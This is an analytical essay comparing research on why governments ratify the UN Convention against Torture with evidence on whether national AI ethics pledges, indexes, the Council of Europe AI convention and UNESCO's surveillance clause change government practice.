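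A committee of ten experts elected by the member states monitors compliance with the convention, mainly by reading reports that governments periodically write about themselves. It can hear complaints from other states only against a government that has accepted Article 21, and complaints from individuals only against one that has accepted Article 22. It can also open a confidential inquiry into systematic torture, unless the state opted out of such inquiries when it joined.

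Egypt illustrates how little the reports can reveal about whether a state tortures. It ratified in 1986 and later told the committee that the convention was part of domestic law and was taught in its police training institutions. The police may well have received that training, but Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, lists Egypt as a country where torture was "common" from 1988 to 1994 and "prevalent" in 1995.

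Governments notice which parts of the treaty carry a risk. Of 122 dictatorships that Vreeland observed between 1984 and 1996, 38 ratified the convention but only five accepted both optional articles. Governments that were copying a global model without thinking would have had little reason to leave out the clauses that let victims complain.

### Legitimacy at a low price

Hafner-Burton and colleagues offer the most developed world-polity account of which states join. By 2002, 124 of roughly 190 states had joined the torture convention. Two thirds of the most abusive governments had ratified it, about the same rate as other states.

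To test this more carefully, they studied 133 states from 1976 to 2002 and seven core human rights treaties. They measured repression by adding two five-level scores, one based on State Department reports and the other on Amnesty International's. They also used a seven-level measure of how far legislatures, courts, ruling parties or armies constrain the head of government. Among states with similar constraints, wealth and trade, repressive governments were as likely as others to have ratified at least one treaty and tended to have ratified more treaties. Separate tests for each treaty gave consistent results.

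Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain this by arguing that ratifying gives a government under criticism some legitimacy and rarely brings a penalty. In Tunisia, for example, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in 1987, ratified the torture convention the next year, set up a human rights commission and brought activists into the government. Foreign criticism died down, and in the 1990s he increased repression.

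In the model, the effect of domestic constraints on ratification depends on how repressive a government is. Among extreme repressors, a ruler with almost no constraints has a predicted 93% chance of having ratified at least one treaty, compared with 73% for a ruler under strong constraints. Among governments that respect rights, constraints instead raise the predicted chance from 92% to more than 99%. Malaysia's government, which was repressive but had to win elections, had ratified only the women's and children's conventions. Observers thought it feared that the opposition would use the others.

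The idea that every state copies a global model can explain why ratification is so common, but not why abusive governments with strong opponents hold back. They hold back because they expect someone at home to use the treaty against them. The study also infers from the pattern of ratification that governments were seeking legitimacy, which it never measures.

Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, reached a similar conclusion about constraints by a different method. She used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet ratified is to do so in a given year, and scored torture at three levels. Among the most democratic states, each step up in torture was associated with about a 30% lower chance of ratifying. Among undemocratic states, she found no reliable difference in ratification between those that tortured and those that did not.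 A democracy that tortures expects its own courts and voters to hold it to the treaty, which makes it reluctant to join.

Two of Hathaway's other results are relevant to imitation. Regimes less than ten years old were more than twice as likely to ratify the torture convention as older ones, which is consistent with new governments wanting to look respectable, whether from conviction or calculation. A state's likelihood of ratifying also rose by a little over 2% for each percentage point of states in its region that had ratified. But that effect disappeared when she controlled for region, so neighbours may have acted alike because they shared a history or culture.

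### Signals to opponents at home

Vreeland started from the fact that, on one of his two measures, dictatorships with more torture ratified the convention at higher rates. Between 1985 and 1996, those with no recorded torture never ratified it, those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those with frequent torture ratified at 5.8%.

He argues that political parties cause both the torture and the ratification. In a one-party or no-party state, people know that the regime will punish any dissent, so few of them risk it and the police torture less. Where a dictator allows several parties, some dissent is legal but the limits are unclear, so more people cross them and the police torture more. The parties also have some influence, which they use to press for concessions. Ratifying an anti-torture treaty is an easy concession to make, particularly without the optional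 articles. A dictator who rules by fear alone faces no such pressure and does not want to suggest that his power has limits.

Several countries changed in the order this argument predicts. Benin legalised parties in 1990 and ratified in 1992, and Malawi legalised them in 1993 and ratified in 1996. In Cameroon, the average torture score on a five-point scale doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 after Paul Biya legalised parties. These cases are suggestive, but many date from the early 1990s, when the end of the Cold War was unsettling dictatorships around the world. In Rwanda, where the score rose from 1.5 to 3.7, a civil war had begun the year before parties became legal. Unrest could have led governments to legalise parties, torture more and ratify the treaty.

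Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, ask why opposition parties would want a promise that does not constrain the dictator. They argue instead that some autocrats sign because they intend to break the treaty and want their opponents to know it.

The argument depends on the extradition clauses. A sitting dictator has little to fear from them, but one who loses power may have no safe country to flee to. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in 1998, and Britain's highest court held that the government could extradite him to Spain for torture committed after Britain ratified the convention in 1988.

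In the model, holding office is worth *C* to the opposition and *R* + *C* to the government. The opposition cannot observe *R*, the extra value that this particular ruler places on power. The government first decides whether to sign. It then chooses a level of repression *t* while the opposition chooses a level of effort *e*, and the government survives with probability

π = *t* / (*t* + *e*)

If it has signed and then falls, its leaders pay a penalty *P*. The government's expected payoff is

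π(*R* + *C*) − *t* − *s*(1 − π)*P*

where *s* is 1 if it signed and 0 if it did not.

The penalty matters only to rulers who think they might lose power. Suppose *P* is 10. A ruler with a 5% chance of falling loses 0.5 on average by signing, and one with a 50% chance loses 5. If the penalty is moderate, the rulers most determined to keep power sign and the others do not. The opposition correctly infers from a signature that the ruler is determined to stay, and puts less effort into removing the government. If the penalty were very small, every autocrat would sign and the opposition would learn nothing, and if it were very large, none would sign.

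Signing then has two opposite effects on torture. The ruler has less reason to repress because the opposition is weaker, but more reason to do so because losing power would be worse. The theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the model on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, of which 74 never signed the Convention. Regimes that later signed had torture scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than those that never did. Signers also lasted longer in office. Opposition activity and torture both appeared to fall after signing, though Hollyer and Rosendorff describe the evidence on opposition as only suggestive.

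The survival finding is weaker support than it looks, because determined rulers would probably last longer with or without a treaty. Hollyer and Rosendorff list this selection effect among their own reasons for expecting the result. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, adds that a ruler who wanted to look ruthless would publicise torture, whereas nearly all governments deny it. She puts the difference in torture between stable autocracies that had and had not ratified at only about 0.4 of a point on Hathaway's five-point scale. Pinochet does not fit the model well. He legalised parties and signed in 1987, as Vreeland would predict, and ratified shortly before he lost the 1988 plebiscite that ended his rule.

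### The missing rewards from abroad

Many scholars had assumed that governments ratify to win aid, trade, investment or praise from foreigners, but few had checked whether these rewards follow. *Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons 2014) tests this for the Convention against Torture, its Article 22, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the covenant's optional complaints procedure.

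For each ratification, they took the five years before it and the six years starting with the year of ratification. They matched each eleven-year period with one from a country that had not ratified but had similar wealth, trade and human rights practices, then compared what the two countries received. Most of the tests covered only partners that had themselves ratified, since those had the most reason to reward others.

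| Possible reward | Result for the torture convention |
|---|---|
| Aid | $1.25 more per person over six years from each donor, not statistically different from zero |
| Preferential trade agreements | No significant increase |
| Bilateral investment treaties | No significant increase |
| Praise from the US State Department | None in 3,625 daily press briefings |
| Criticism from Amnesty International | No significant reduction |

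The European Union offered slightly more praise. In its 34,335 press releases from 1985 to 2010, Nielsen and Simmons found 16 that praised countries for joining or carrying out any human rights agreement and 31 that criticised countries for breaking one. Ratifying therefore gave the EU a commitment to cite when criticising a government. Diplomatic visits did not increase after ratification. Aid officials in Norway and Germany, two donors that care about human rights, said they did not make aid depend on ratification.

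Ratifying the covenant or Article 22 raised the chance of a trade agreement within six years by about 2.5 percentage points, but actual trade did not grow. The aid result is less conclusive than the others. The data are compatible with a reward of up to $2.60 per person, compared with the $7.40 per person that the average donor gave each country over the same period. The aid test could therefore have missed a modest reward, though only 16 of 448 alternative versions of the test indicated one.

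These results are strong evidence against the idea that states sign to earn general goodwill from rich democracies. A government might have hoped for a reward that never came, but it should have given up that hope after seeing dozens of others ratify and get nothing. However, an average across all ratifications reveals little about bargains with written terms, such as the requirement that a country join the European Convention on Human Rights before it can join the European Union.

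Explanations that treat ratification as a signal to a domestic audience also survive, because they do not require foreign governments to notice it. In Vreeland's account, a dictator ratifies to placate opposition parties, while in Hollyer and Rosendorff's the aim is to intimidate them. The world-polity explanation survives only in part. If officials ratify because they take it for granted that a proper state does so, they need no reward. But the claim that abusive governments ratify to gain legitimacy abroad is harder to sustain when foreign governments hardly mention ratification. Nielsen and Simmons also doubt the claim's logic, because observers who watch a government's conduct closely enough to criticise it are unlikely to be reassured by a signature.

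### How a treaty gives people at home something to use

Simmons set out the fullest version of the domestic-mobilisation explanation in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She agrees with the sceptics that states have little interest in enforcing each other's human rights obligations. The people with the most at stake live in the country that joins a treaty, and the treaty can help them in three ways.

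A treaty can change a government's agenda. Other states negotiate it on their own timetable, and the government must then decide whether to ratify it and put it before the legislature. A minister who had no plans to discuss police interrogation now has to take a position on it, and activists have an occasion to press for reform.

A ratified treaty can also support litigation. Judges in some countries can apply it directly, while in others the legislature must first write it into domestic law. Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink, whose research Simmons cites, found much more domestic human rights litigation in countries with specific treaty commitments. Thania Sanchez found that ratifying the torture convention led many Latin American countries, but not all, to change their criminal codes.

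Finally, the treaty can encourage people to organise. Simmons reasons that they weigh what they would gain from a campaign against its chance of success. A treaty can raise both, by showing people what they are entitled to and by making the demand harder for a government to dismiss. Some invented numbers show why she expects the largest effect in countries between democracy and dictatorship:

| Type of regime | Gain from success | Chance of success | Expected gain |
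|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Partly democratic or in transition | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Stable autocracy | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |

If the burden of organising a campaign is 1, only people in the middle row will start one. Citizens of a stable democracy could win but already have most of the rights in question. Citizens of a stable autocracy have a lot to gain but almost no chance of winning. Simmons gives the Tiananmen Square protests as an example.

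In Simmons's statistical analysis, the convention reduced torture in countries between the most stable democracies and the most stable autocracies, but not in either of those groups. She supported this result with case studies of campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel, since a correlation can't show who used the treaty or how. Chilton and Posner warn that effects found in selected groups of countries may be due to chance. That warning applies here, though Simmons had a theory that predicted the effect in the countries where she found it.

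Under her theory, a treaty may later cause trouble for the governments that ratify it, which makes it more puzzling that they ratify at all. She thinks most are sincere and ratify treaties they already favour. Some copy their neighbours when they think they can get away with it. Autocrats are also more likely than democratic leaders to ratify near the end of their time in power, perhaps to appease people at home for a while and leave the consequences to a successor.

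### Courts, and leaders who fear losing office

Mobilisation can also provoke repression. Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter, in *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* (2013), model rulers for whom ratification makes both protests and lawsuits more likely. Rulers who could easily lose power worry most about protests, because they may be out of office before a lawsuit reaches trial. Secure rulers can survive protests and expect to be in office when the lawsuits arrive, so repressing less is safer for them. In Conrad and Ritter's data, the torture convention improved rights protection under secure leaders and had no effect under insecure ones.

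Conrad and Ritter's finding is hard to reconcile with Simmons's, because leaders in transitional countries are often insecure. Both can be true, since a popular president may be safe in office while the country's institutions are still changing. But Simmons's account suggests looking at countries where citizens have a chance to press for change, while Conrad and Ritter's suggests looking at governments that are not struggling to stay in power.

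Two studies agree that a country's courts affect its decision to join the convention. Conrad's *Divergent Incentives for Dictators* distinguishes the effects of opposition parties and effective judiciaries, which may exist under the same dictator. An opposition party gives him reason both to sign the convention and to go on torturing, while an effective judiciary makes him expect consequences later if he signs. Powell and Staton's *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* treats joining and complying as a single decision, because a government that expects trouble in its courts will consider that before it ratifies. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite Powell and Staton's count that, in an average year, 83% of signatories violated some part of the convention and 42% did so systematically.

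### What survey experiments add

An experimenter can tell a random half of a group about a treaty and compare their answers with the other half's. This avoids the selection effects that bias comparisons between countries.

Simmons asked students, academics and conference participants in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of them also read that the torture convention bans such abuse and that their country had ratified it. In the United States, 67% of those who read this said yes, compared with 56% of the others. In Colombia, the figures were 50% and 37%.

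The extra sentence mentioned both a ban and a treaty, so either could have changed people's minds. Adam Chilton's *The Influence of International Human Rights Agreements on Public Opinion* (2014) addressed this problem by surveying American adults about solitary confinement. One group read that critics say the practice violates prisoners' human rights, another read that critics say it violates treaties the United States has signed, and a control group read neither. Mentioning human rights in general made no difference. People who read about the treaties were roughly 4% more likely to support reform.

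These experiments are good evidence that a legal commitment can make a moral argument more persuasive, at least to a few people in a hundred. They do not show that citizens ordinarily hear about treaties, that those who change their minds go on to protest or vote differently, or that governments respond. Most respondents have also been American, and Simmons expects treaties to matter least in stable democracies like the United States.

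One experiment is more directly relevant to soft law. In *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law* (2016), Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck and David Victor asked experienced campaigners how much harder their work would be without certain agreements. The campaigners expected more difficulty without the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not binding, and still more without the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is, mainly because litigation and holding governments to account would be harder. Campaigners may overrate their own tools, but their answers suggest that a voluntary AI text could help them somewhat, though less than a treaty would.

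### Conditions to check for AI

The torture studies suggest four conditions under which a commitment changes practice. A researcher can check each of them in a country that has made an AI pledge.

- **An independent body can rule against the government.** For AI, this means a court, auditor or regulator with the power to make an agency change or withdraw a system. Its past decisions, and whether agencies obeyed them, are better evidence than its legal powers.
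- **The people affected have something to gain and a realistic chance of winning.** They must know that the system exists, lack adequate protection under current law, and be able to organise or sue. With torture, this combination was most common in transitional countries. With AI it may be common in old democracies too, because many of them had few rules on automated decisions when they made their pledges.
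- **Someone has turned the promise into domestic law or procedure.** The evidence would be a statute, purchasing rule or audit standard that dates from after the pledge and cites it or copies its wording.
- **The government does not depend on the practice to stay in power.** A pledge should then change software that checks benefit claims sooner than software that tracks opponents, and it should change little under leaders who are close to losing office.

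The evidence for independent courts is the most consistent, while the evidence on leaders' security comes largely from one model and its test. If agencies changed how they use AI soon after a pledge in a country that met none of these conditions, that would count against the domestic-mobilisation explanation.

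## AI ethics commitments in 135 countries: how many are put into practice

Researchers have to check those conditions one country at a time. Others have tried to measure the gap between pledges and practice worldwide, by reading national AI strategies or looking for signs that governments have acted on them. They found near-universal agreement on ethics but much less consistent action, and something as modest as a consultation can count as action.

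### Agreement on paper

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries. By the end of 2025, 95 had published one and another 30 were writing one. Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that were not in English or not public and counted updated versions separately, which left 74 documents. They recorded which goals, methods and principles each document contained and copied out the passage supporting each judgement.

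| Element | Strategies that include it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The world-polity explanation predicts much of this. Canada published what is usually regarded as the first national strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had one. Strategies are now spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. African strategies follow the African Union's continental strategy especially closely, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments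 with little AI expertise used it as a model. In the Nordic and Baltic countries, national strategies share the regional text's broad ethical values but differ from it on goals and methods.

Other explanations fit the same pattern. A government that wants to be a leader in AI, as most of these do, has good reason to publish what investors and partners expect to read. Officials in different countries may also have faced similar problems and reached similar conclusions. Faveri and Bhasin describe what was copied and when, but leave the causes to later research.

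Simple copying does not easily explain why governments copied so selectively. Writing "human rights" in a strategy takes no more effort than writing "ethics", yet fewer than a third of the strategies make human rights a goal. Timing may be part of the reason, since 46 of the 74 strategies date from 2021 or earlier and UNESCO's members did not adopt their Recommendation, which emphasizes human rights, until November 2021. The world-polity explanation could also hold if governments were copying the model of a competitive economy, which includes ethics as a standard element. That is plausible, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if "the global model" means whatever most states copied.

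The claim that strategies are growing more alike is less certain than the totals. Faveri and Bhasin charted how many strategies mentioned each element in each year, but the number of strategies published ranged from 3 in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They acknowledge that a rise in mentions may only reflect a rise in the number of strategies published.

### Commitments that someone can enforce

A principle can appear in every country's declaration even if no one can enforce it. *Ethics Without Teeth* (2026) makes this point by comparing 54 AI ethics declarations from 2017 to 2025, of which 45 are national and nine come from bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the European Union. The sample favours declarations that earlier studies treated as prominent. A single researcher recorded the principles each document listed.

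The study reports "universal adoption" of principles including fairness and privacy, which each scored 100%. A principle scores 100% if more than half of the declarations in each of four regions (Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas) list it, so individual declarations can still omit it. A quarter of the European declarations omitted fairness, for example.

*Ethics Without Teeth* also separates commitments into three tiers of enforceability: declarative, procedural and institutionalised. For a benefits agency, a promise to treat claimants fairly would be declarative. A rule that staff must test software for bias before using it would be procedural, and a commitment backed by a regulator that can block the software would be institutionalised. Counts of principles don't distinguish between these commitments, because each contains the word "fairness".

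A commitment's legal form also determines how easily a government can drop it. Italy's 2025 AI law includes protections for children and brings deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) under the criminal law. Repealing it would take another act of parliament. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI listed consumer and worker protection among its principles, and his successor cancelled it without an act of Congress.

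### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI is the broadest attempt to find out what governments do after adopting principles. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, first published it in 2024. The Center released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, Financial Nigeria reported.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* (2026) sets out the method and main results. The Center turned global commitments, including the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD Principles, into indicators that researchers could look for. It hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. Local experts can read documents in the national language, whereas Faveri and Bhasin's sample included only documents in English.

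The basic unit is a framework that covers a topic, such as children's rights or transparency. In the first edition, a framework could be a law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline, so a statute and a passage in a strategy could each count as one. The second edition distinguishes more clearly between having a framework and carrying it out. To assess the latter, its researchers looked for institutions, oversight mechanisms, programmes, standards, monitoring systems, budgets, consultations and "other concrete actions".

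| | All countries | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 27 |
| Topics with a framework per country, first edition | – | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Topics with a framework per country, second edition | – | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Frameworks that are non-binding | – | 42% | 78% |
| Active frameworks with evidence of implementation | 55% | about 65% (estimate) | 45% |

The Global South here means, broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Center gives no implementation rate for the Global North, but its other figures allow an estimate. Judging by the average scores, about 39 of the 135 countries are in the North. Each has more than twice as many topics with a framework as a southern country, so the two groups contribute similar numbers of cases. The northern rate must therefore be about 65% to bring the overall rate to 55%.

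Recent commitments are mostly soft law. Of 215 recent AI frameworks, 164 are non-binding.

The implementation rate probably overstates how much practice has changed. A ministry that sets up a committee on children and AI and gives it a budget has carried out part of its policy, even if no school or welfare office has changed the software it uses. Researchers can also miss real changes, because an agency may test its models carefully and publish nothing about it. But governments usually announce their programmes, so this error is probably less common than overstatement.

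### How a rising count can widen the gap

The average country in the Global South had frameworks on 4.7 topics in the second edition. At an implementation rate of 45%, there are signs of action on about 2.1 of them.

The Center published no comparable rate for the first edition, when the average was 2.5 topics. If the rate was also 45% then, the figures changed like this:

| Topics per Global South country | First edition | Second edition |
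|---|---|---|
| With a framework | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| With evidence of implementation | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Without such evidence | 1.4 | 2.6 |

In this example, action nearly doubled, and so did the number of pledges without action. To keep that number at 1.4, governments would have had to raise their implementation rate from 45% to about 71% while also nearly doubling the number of topics they covered. Governments have also had less time to act on newer frameworks. One that published a policy in August 2025 had only weeks before the evidence period closed. Some of the gap may therefore be delay rather than decoupling, which means a lasting gap. A third edition could separate the two by checking whether the frameworks of 2024 and 2025 had led to action by then.

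Governments in the Global North carry out a larger share of their commitments than those in the Global South, but they have made so many more that a greater number show no evidence of action. At the estimated northern rate of 65%, the average northern country has 3.9 topics with a framework and no evidence of action, more than the average southern country.

All these figures are rough. An average of 2.1 topics could mean that most countries act on two, or that a few act on ten and many on none. The growth from 2.5 to 4.7 is also uncertain, because the Global Center on AI Governance changed its methods between editions. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) explains that the Center updated its measurement framework after consulting regional experts, revised how it collected data and recruited researchers through an open call. The Center describes the additional cases as "identified" since the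 first edition, so some may be older policies that the earlier researchers missed.

### Points for having signed

Scores from the first edition need even more care, because a country could earn points for making a pledge. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2024) reports that international cooperation was the highest-scoring of 19 topics, and that most countries scored well on it by citing their adoption of the UNESCO Recommendation. A researcher who used the total score to test whether the Recommendation changed practice would therefore be counting its adoption as part of the change.

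*Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024), by IDFI, a Georgian research organisation that worked on the index, reports that Georgia scored 28.30 out of 100 for government frameworks and 7.93 for government initiatives. Its score for "responsible AI capacities" was higher, partly because it had adhered to the UNESCO text, as had all the other countries in the index.

The frameworks score can also count rules that cover only one sector. Georgia had no national AI policy, but a single central bank order on the risks of statistical and AI models addressed five of the nine topics under "responsible AI governance". The order applies only to banking and finance, so it does not bind police forces or welfare offices. Georgia's data protection law does not mention AI, but it gives people a right to contest automated decisions, which may matter more in practice than the UNESCO pledge.

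Adams and colleagues also multiplied the raw results by coefficients built from World Bank and Freedom House ratings of matters such as the rule of law, government effectiveness and corruption. This is sensible, since a policy is worth less where officials ignore policies, but it gives a well-governed country a higher score than a badly governed one with the same evidence on AI. Nobody can therefore use the adjusted scores to test whether well-governed countries handle AI better, because that assumption is built into them.

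The most important limit, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge, is that the first edition did not measure how far governments design and adopt AI systems in line with responsible AI standards. Instead, it used records of government action as a proxy for how well the frameworks perform.

### Governments' own systems

The second edition comes closest to measuring state practice in its findings on the AI systems that governments run themselves. The use of AI in public services was the weakest of its five broad areas. The Global Center on AI Governance found some form of transparency framework in 58% of countries, but only 18%, or about 24 countries, require disclosure of government AI systems.

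The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because voluntary guidelines count toward the first but only requirements count toward the second. Even so, the difference is hard to explain by a lack of capacity, since a government that can write transparency rules for companies could also make its ministries list their own software. Canadian and British experience with algorithm registers also shows that a requirement alone is not enough.

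The first edition found that only 24 of 138 countries had frameworks for the public purchase of AI, while 43 had frameworks for impact assessments and 35 for remedies when AI causes harm. In one of the more concrete cases, Chile's government issued standard bidding documents in which it asks AI suppliers to use statistical measures of fairness and analyse their systems for bias. Checking whether buyers enforce those terms would require contract files.

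African results offer a rough test of whether governments are unable or unwilling to act. Across the 39 African countries in the second edition, researchers found evidence of implementation for 65.52% of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. A general shortage of staff and money should have held back both. The difference does not prove unwillingness, because training courses may be easier to run than audits and foreign donors may be readier to pay for them. It does show that these governments can act on some AI policies, but usually not those on ethics.

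The Center also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. This figure is a minimum, and comparisons between countries can easily mislead. In Africa, the documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI were in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, and Kenya and Ghana are among the continent's five highest scorers. Perhaps good policies did not prevent misuse, or perhaps misuse is easier to document in countries with active journalists and civil society groups. The torture data are uncertain in the same way, because stricter monitoring can make a country's record look worse.

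### What governments' own reports can prove

The OECD's 2024 report on its AI Principles relied mostly on what governments reported about themselves. The OECD's database of government policy initiatives has since grown, and Faveri and Bhasin put it at more than 1,000 across more than 70 jurisdictions.

A government can describe its policy accurately and still reveal little about its practice, as Egypt did in its reports to the torture committee. For example, it could report a new ethics course for officials while those officials go on using an untested model. A missing entry is no more informative, because the official who supplies the data may just have been too busy to fill it in.

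Admissions of failure are generally more trustworthy than claims of success, because governments have less reason to invent failures. The most informative findings in the OECD's report are therefore the unflattering ones, above all that few governments monitored their own strategies. Without monitoring, a government cannot know whether its agencies comply, so even an honest official would have nothing reliable to report.

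Independent ratings avoid the conflict of interest but still face the shortage of evidence. The Global Center's researchers have little to work with in countries where ministries publish little. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a separate assessment of national AI policies and practices, covered 30 countries at first and 75 by 2022. The organisation changed its metrics between editions to take account of the UNESCO Recommendation, so a country's rating could change without any change in its conduct.

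### The Council of Europe convention

A binding treaty would allow a closer comparison with the human rights research. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. A state that signs is bound by the treaty's terms only if it also ratifies the treaty, and only once enough states have ratified it for it to enter into force.

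Parties to the convention must apply it to AI used by public authorities and by private firms acting for them. They must assess and manage risks to human rights, and give people the information and procedures they need to challenge harmful uses. For other private firms, a state may either apply the convention's duties or choose different measures.

The AI convention's exemptions cover much of what human rights groups worry about most. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. A government could therefore follow the convention in its welfare offices while its intelligence service used facial recognition that the treaty did not require it to assess. The torture convention, by contrast, allows no exception even in war. The AI convention also has no court or individual complaints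 procedure of its own. Parties report to a conference of the other parties, so enforcement will again depend mostly on domestic institutions.

The convention's early signers included states that already scored highly on AI governance. *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024) lists the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States as the five highest-scoring countries in the first index, which used evidence up to November 2023, ten months before the convention opened. On the first day, Britain and the United States signed for themselves, and the European Union's signature covered the other three. If these countries handle AI better than non-signers in 2030, a selection effect will be an obvious possible explanation.

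Georgia also signed on the first day, after coming 60th in the index with 17.83 points. Weaker performers like Georgia are more interesting cases because they have more room to change. European Union members are especially unhelpful for testing the convention because the Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks before the signing. The Act is binding law with penalties, so it could easily be the cause of any later improvement in Dutch or German agencies.

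### Why the data do not show a causal effect

To show that a commitment changed practice, a researcher needs some idea of what the government would have done without it. Almost every country adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, which leaves almost no non-adopters for comparison. Comparing the two editions of the index doesn't isolate the Recommendation's effect either, because the measurements changed and generative AI spread quickly. By the time of the second edition, 53% of the world's population had used it. A government that saw its citizens and civil servants adopt chatbots had reason to write rules and run training courses even without the Recommendation.

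Some governments act without a framework. In the second edition, 71 countries had a framework on AI literacy, but researchers found evidence of activity in 106, so at least 35 countries were acting without one. In the first edition, 37 governments had initiatives on gender equality, but only 24 had frameworks. When a country has both a framework and activity, the framework may have produced the activity, or officials may have written down what they were already doing.

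The index could support a better test because the Center publishes its country-level data, which would let a researcher compare topics within the same country. Suppose the share of topics with government action rose from 20% to 50% among those that gained a framework between the two editions, and from 20% to 35% among those in the same countries that gained none. The frameworks might then account for 15 of the 30 percentage points gained by the first group. This comparison would control for lasting differences between countries, such as wealth and the strength of their courts, and for any general rise in attention to AI.

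There would still be a selection effect inside each government. Ministers tend to write frameworks on subjects they already plan to act on. For example, a minister who has found money for a training programme will often publish a skills policy to go with it. To rule out this effect, researchers would need the agencies' own dated records of what officials had planned and paid for before the framework appeared.

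## The UNESCO ban on mass surveillance and social scoring

Most AI principles are too vague for anyone to prove that a government has broken them. One sentence in paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation, which UNESCO's members adopted in November 2021, is more definite: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people on their general conduct and treating them better or worse as a result. Mass surveillance means monitoring whole populations instead of particular suspects.

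### What the clause prohibits

UNESCO's press release, reprinted in India Education Diary as *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, says the text "explicitly bans" mass surveillance and social scoring. That description is generous, because the document is voluntary and its wording is "should not." South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who spoke for the text, called such technologies invasive but named no country that used them.

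The Recommendation does not define "mass surveillance" or "social scoring", which leaves governments room to deny a breach. For example, a city might connect 5,000 cameras to a list of 200 wanted people, and the software would scan every passer-by to find a few. Critics would call this mass surveillance, but police would defend it as a targeted search.

The clause also appears in the part of the text that lists principles. A later part sets out actions for governments, and its provisions on surveillance are much weaker. Paragraph 72 calls for privacy safeguards that address "concerns such as surveillance", and paragraph 62 calls for oversight of AI that states acquire for policing. Neither calls for governments to list their surveillance systems, stop buying them or switch them off.

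### How governments negotiated it

A group of 24 experts wrote the first version in the spring of 2020. A public consultation then drew more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation* (2020). Between formal sessions in April and June 2021, government delegates spent 12 days on paragraphs 26 to 134 and worked through more than 300 amendments.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records many disagreements. Singapore worried that sharing code could infringe privacy and intellectual property. Japan wanted to leave open whether AI could have legal personality. Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. But the report records no objection to the surveillance clause, and it does not mention China. States could ask for their reservations to appear in the report, so any government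 that strongly opposed the clause could easily have put its objection on record.

Russia focused on limiting the follow-up. It proposed the phrase "on a voluntary basis", which the other states accepted. It also argued that the monitoring section overemphasized evaluation, that evaluation was not UNESCO's job, and that UNESCO's assessment tools should be available only on request. Other delegates replied that they had already restricted this help to "interested Member States".

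Russia's conduct fits the rational-signalling explanation, since a government that expects to ignore a prohibition mainly needs to weaken any procedure that might expose its violations. But governments also dislike outside inspection for other reasons, and one delegation's behaviour is weak evidence of why the others kept quiet.

### Reports and Readiness Assessments

States do not ratify UNESCO recommendations. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* explains that members are instead invited to report on what they have done, generally every four years. When members adopted the AI recommendation, then director-general Audrey Azoulay said that they would have to report regularly, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The recommendation itself sets no reporting interval and no penalty for failing to report.

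The response to another UNESCO recommendation gives some idea of the likely response to the one on AI. The same conference adopted a recommendation on open science, and 77 countries contributed to the first report on it, according to Japan's National Diet Library (2025). That is about 40% of UNESCO's members. UNESCO (2025) measures progress on the AI recommendation with a different tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which it was then applying in more than 70 countries.

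UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure. An independent consultant or research organisation fills it in with help from a national team that includes government officials. The result is a country report and a list of recommended reforms. UNESCO does not use the questionnaire to rank countries.

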